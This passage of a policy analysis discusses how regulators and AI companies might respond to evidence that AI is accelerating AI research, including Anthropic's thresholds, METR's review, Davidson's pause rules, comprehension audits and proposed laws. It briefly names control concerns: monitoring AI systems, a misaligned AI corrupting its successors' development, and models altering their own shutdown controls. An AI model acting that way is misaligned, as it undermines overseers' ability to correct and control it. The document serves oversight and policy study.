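Outsiders still can't check the decision. According to Zinner, the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when. Anthropic also stopped METR from publishing evidence that included forecasts for future models. A regulator that received only the word "met" would not know whether to expect a doubling next month or next year.

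The threshold for automated AI research has also changed, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on the update. The Next Web reports that Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons as well, from AI that can "significantly help" an attacker to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says the definitions went from simple statements to more detailed ones. Detail can make a threshold easier to apply, but when a company rewrites a threshold it is close to reaching, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has clarified the threshold or moved it. A government could avoid this problem by setting a fixed definition itself, or by requiring the company to report against the old version for a year after any change.

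Anthropic also chose where to announce the result, and it did so in a document written for investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that sells shares has legal reasons to warn buyers about risks. A developer with no plans to go public might cross a similar threshold without telling anyone.

Outside review is only a partial remedy. METR agreed with the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's February report but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but The Next Web reported in August that the trust had not asked for one.

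Anthropic also decides how to respond. Under the policy, it plans to record critical development activity and use AI to look for security threats from staff and AI systems, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and better tests of the safeguards on its products. Zinner does not list a pause among these plans. The policy makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

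Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic put off its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November and called it "very substantial". At Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year on its capability index, six weeks of progress is about 3 points, less than half the gap between its best internal model and its best public one. Amodei also asked Congress for rules, which would bind his competitors too.

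### Davidson's warning signs and a pause

*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025), a rough research note from Forethought, had already proposed a stricter design in March 2025. Under it, a company would have to pause if warning signs appeared, unless it already had certain protections.

Davidson sets the danger level at AI that triples the pace of software progress, which comes from better algorithms, data and tools rather than more computing power. If the computing needed to train a model of a given ability used to halve every year, it would instead fall to an eighth each year. He thinks AI would probably have to automate more than three quarters of research tasks to achieve this.

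He proposes two early warning signs. The first is that the company makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, measured at the 2020 to 2023 pace, and AI is plausibly the cause. The long period guards against flukes. The second requires only one year's worth of progress in six months, but AI must very likely be the cause.

A simple calculation shows how long these rules would take to work if the pace rose suddenly and then stayed constant.

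| New pace, compared with 2020–23 | Delay under the 18-month rule | Delay under the six-month rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18 months | 6 months |
| 3 times | 9 months | 3 months |
| 5 times | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |

Davidson wants companies to measure progress every two months, which could lengthen each delay by up to two months. If the pace tripled overnight, a company would spend most of a year at his danger level before the 18-month rule required it to stop. His second warning sign covers this case. The company would test whether AI can do research tasks without help, and would pause if AI could do enough of them that a tripling might soon follow. The test could use ten tasks, for example, with five as the limit.

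To continue after either warning, the company would need enough security to stop a well-resourced state from stealing its models, and safeguards to prevent a misaligned AI from corrupting the development of its successors. An outside organisation would also have to approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. Davidson suggests, with less emphasis, that each company set itself a speed limit. A company could exceed its limit to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, but several companies might claim this exception at once.

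Davidson's first warning sign is easier to trigger than Anthropic's doubling because it counts only software progress. If software accounts for two thirds of overall progress, as Ryan Greenblatt estimates, doubling the rate of software progress makes overall progress only 1.67 times as fast. METR's central figure for Anthropic was 1.9, which would require software to improve about 2.4 times as fast if training compute kept growing at its old rate. Davidson's rule might therefore have called for a pause when Anthropic's threshold had not quite been met. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3, software would be improving about 1.5 times as fast and neither threshold would be met.

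The comparison is rough because the baselines differ, and Davidson's baseline could also cause false alarms. If a company's pace of software progress had doubled in April 2024, when the best public scores began to rise faster, his 18-month rule would have required at least a temporary pause in October 2025 while the company investigated the cause. Reasoning models, a human invention, would probably have triggered that pause. Davidson accepts this risk and notes that many of the protections may be needed even if progress is speeding up for other reasons.

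### Metrics with no trigger values

Most published figures have no such rule attached. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed values at which its metrics would trigger limits. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for the overall pace of progress, but not for the share of research that Claude leads. That share could rise from 26 to 90 percent without Anthropic breaking any commitment tied to the figure.

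Choosing a value that should trigger government action is hard. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Respondents doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the explosion in capabilities that people fear. A limit on agent hours, for example, would be precise but only loosely related to how fast models improve.

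Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people still understand the research. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it, who must explain without help from AI its design, how the code behaves and how they did the work. Together they must cover every key aspect, but they don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does if nobody in the field could.

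If they fail, they stop work on that piece, and on any release that depends on it, until they can explain it. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release models. Such a rule seems necessary. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that he barely looks at raw code anymore, and an Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have "no idea" what they have been doing.

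A government can act on an audit of this kind without knowing exactly how fast research is going. But the audit would be a poor early warning of rapid progress, because a team that understood its work perfectly could still double its speed. It would work best as a condition for continuing the research after another measure had indicated rapid progress.

### The case for limits instead of reports

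Some advocates think reporting is too weak a response to a technology whose developers say it could become dangerous. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, argued on 28 September that private AI companies "cannot be trusted to police themselves". *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) calls on countries to press the companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers know how to make it safe.

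The US administration has encouraged companies to police themselves on safety, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press article. If officials don't intend to intervene, even an excellent report on how developers use their models will change little.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill called the Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes a summary he gave CNBC. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. The agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors inside every frontier developer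 would report directly to it. Employees who disabled safeguards would face criminal penalties.

The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, without banning developers from the start from using their own models in AI research.

Supporters of limits can point out that Anthropic acknowledged noticing an acceleration only after it had happened, and that it met its threshold without any legal duty to slow down. A rule already in force would not depend on officials reading a report in time, agreeing on what it meant and having the political will to respond.

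Developers have been less consistent about what should trigger intervention. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft in which Anthropic proposed that the government block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A doubling of research speed would not meet that test by itself. Six weeks later, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was asking for a speed limit.

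### Why limits need figures too

The best reply from supporters of reporting is that nobody can set a limit on the pace of AI progress, or check compliance with it, without measuring that pace. Suppose Congress capped progress at 1.5 times its pace before AI helped with the research. Regulators would need an agreed index of progress, a baseline and scores for unreleased models. Even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3, which would be legal, or 3, which would be twice the limit.

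A ban on recursive self-improvement has a similar problem. Claude does none of Anthropic's measured research tasks with full autonomy, so a ban on the fully autonomous form would not stop anything at Anthropic today. A broader ban on any use of AI to improve AI could cover an engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a training script. To set a threshold between these extremes, the new agency would need a scale like Epoch AI's automation levels and evidence of where companies fall on it.

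Anthropic expects its measurements to change if developers coordinate to slow down, so the figures would help show whether a slowdown was working. If AI's share of the research kept rising and internal scores kept accelerating, other companies would have reason to ask whether Anthropic was keeping to the agreement.

But some limits need much less data. Bodkin and colleagues mention two proposals by the same authors, one to cap the computing power used for capabilities research and one to make companies wait before they use a new model for AI research. A regulator could check that a company had waited by looking at records of when staff received access, without estimating how much faster the model made them work. Brakel wants governments to invest in technology for verifying how companies use their hardware, which would help to enforce a cap. The need for figures is therefore a strong objection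 to a speed limit but a weaker one to a cap on computing or a waiting period, and poor measurement does not justify delaying basic security.

### Four responses to a report of doubled speed

If a developer reported that its models were improving twice as fast as a year earlier, officials could ask questions, send evaluators, tighten security or restrict the research. They would need to be much more certain to restrict research than to ask questions, because a mistaken restriction could cost billions, while unnecessary questions would waste a few days of staff time.

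A simple rule is to act if

P > c / B

where P is the probability that progress has really doubled, c is what the response costs whether or not it has, and B is the loss that the response would avert if it has. The figures in this table are invented.

| Response | Cost (c) | Loss averted (B) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | $0.1 million | $100 million | 0.1% |
| Send evaluators | $5 million | $500 million | 1% |
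| Tighten security | $500 million | $5 billion | 10% |
| Restrict research for a year | $20 billion | $40 billion | 50% |

Almost any unexplained jump in a reported figure would justify asking the company questions, even a jump in agent hours that might turn out to mean nothing. The official should ask what baseline the company used, whether it had changed any definitions, how its computing power and staff had grown, and how its newest internal model scored. The company could answer most of this within days. The House of Commons committee took this step when it asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Anthropic refused, which shows that officials may need the legal power to compel an answer.

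A second sign, such as an internal score above the old trend, would be more than enough reason to send evaluators. They would check the raw data and look for the cause. If they took eleven weeks, as METR did, a company moving at double speed would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in about five months. The official should therefore consider security without waiting for their findings.

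The case for tightening security depends less on how fast models are improving than on what they can do and how badly a thief or a misaligned model could misuse them. OpenAI acted on incomplete evidence of this kind when it restricted work on Astra in August. An official could likewise require stricter limits on access to model weights and more monitoring of agents on a one-in-ten chance that the acceleration was real. These measures would still help protect the company from theft if the reported figure proved wrong.

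Restricting research requires much better evidence, and METR's estimate shows how hard that is to get. If its range of 1.3 to 3 covers the middle 90 percent of the possibilities, spread in a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the pace of progress has at least doubled would be about 48 percent, just below the level in the table. The chance that progress is at least 1.5 times as fast would be about 86 percent. The same evidence could therefore justify a restriction with far more confidence if the law set its trigger at 1.5 instead of 2, but the lower trigger would also restrict companies sooner.

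The official would also have to know the cause of the speedup. Limiting the use of AI agents would do little about an acceleration that came mainly from extra chips for experiments. If there were an 80 percent chance that AI was the main cause, whatever the size of the speedup, the chance that progress had doubled mainly because of AI would be only 38 percent.

An official needs less certainty to justify a short restriction than a long one. To continue the invented example, a three-month limit might cost $5 billion and avert $20 billion of losses by giving the company time to improve its safeguards, so a 25 percent chance of those losses would justify it. The limit could expire automatically unless evaluators confirmed the acceleration. The official would need the legal power to impose it, and the SAFE AI Act is still a draft.
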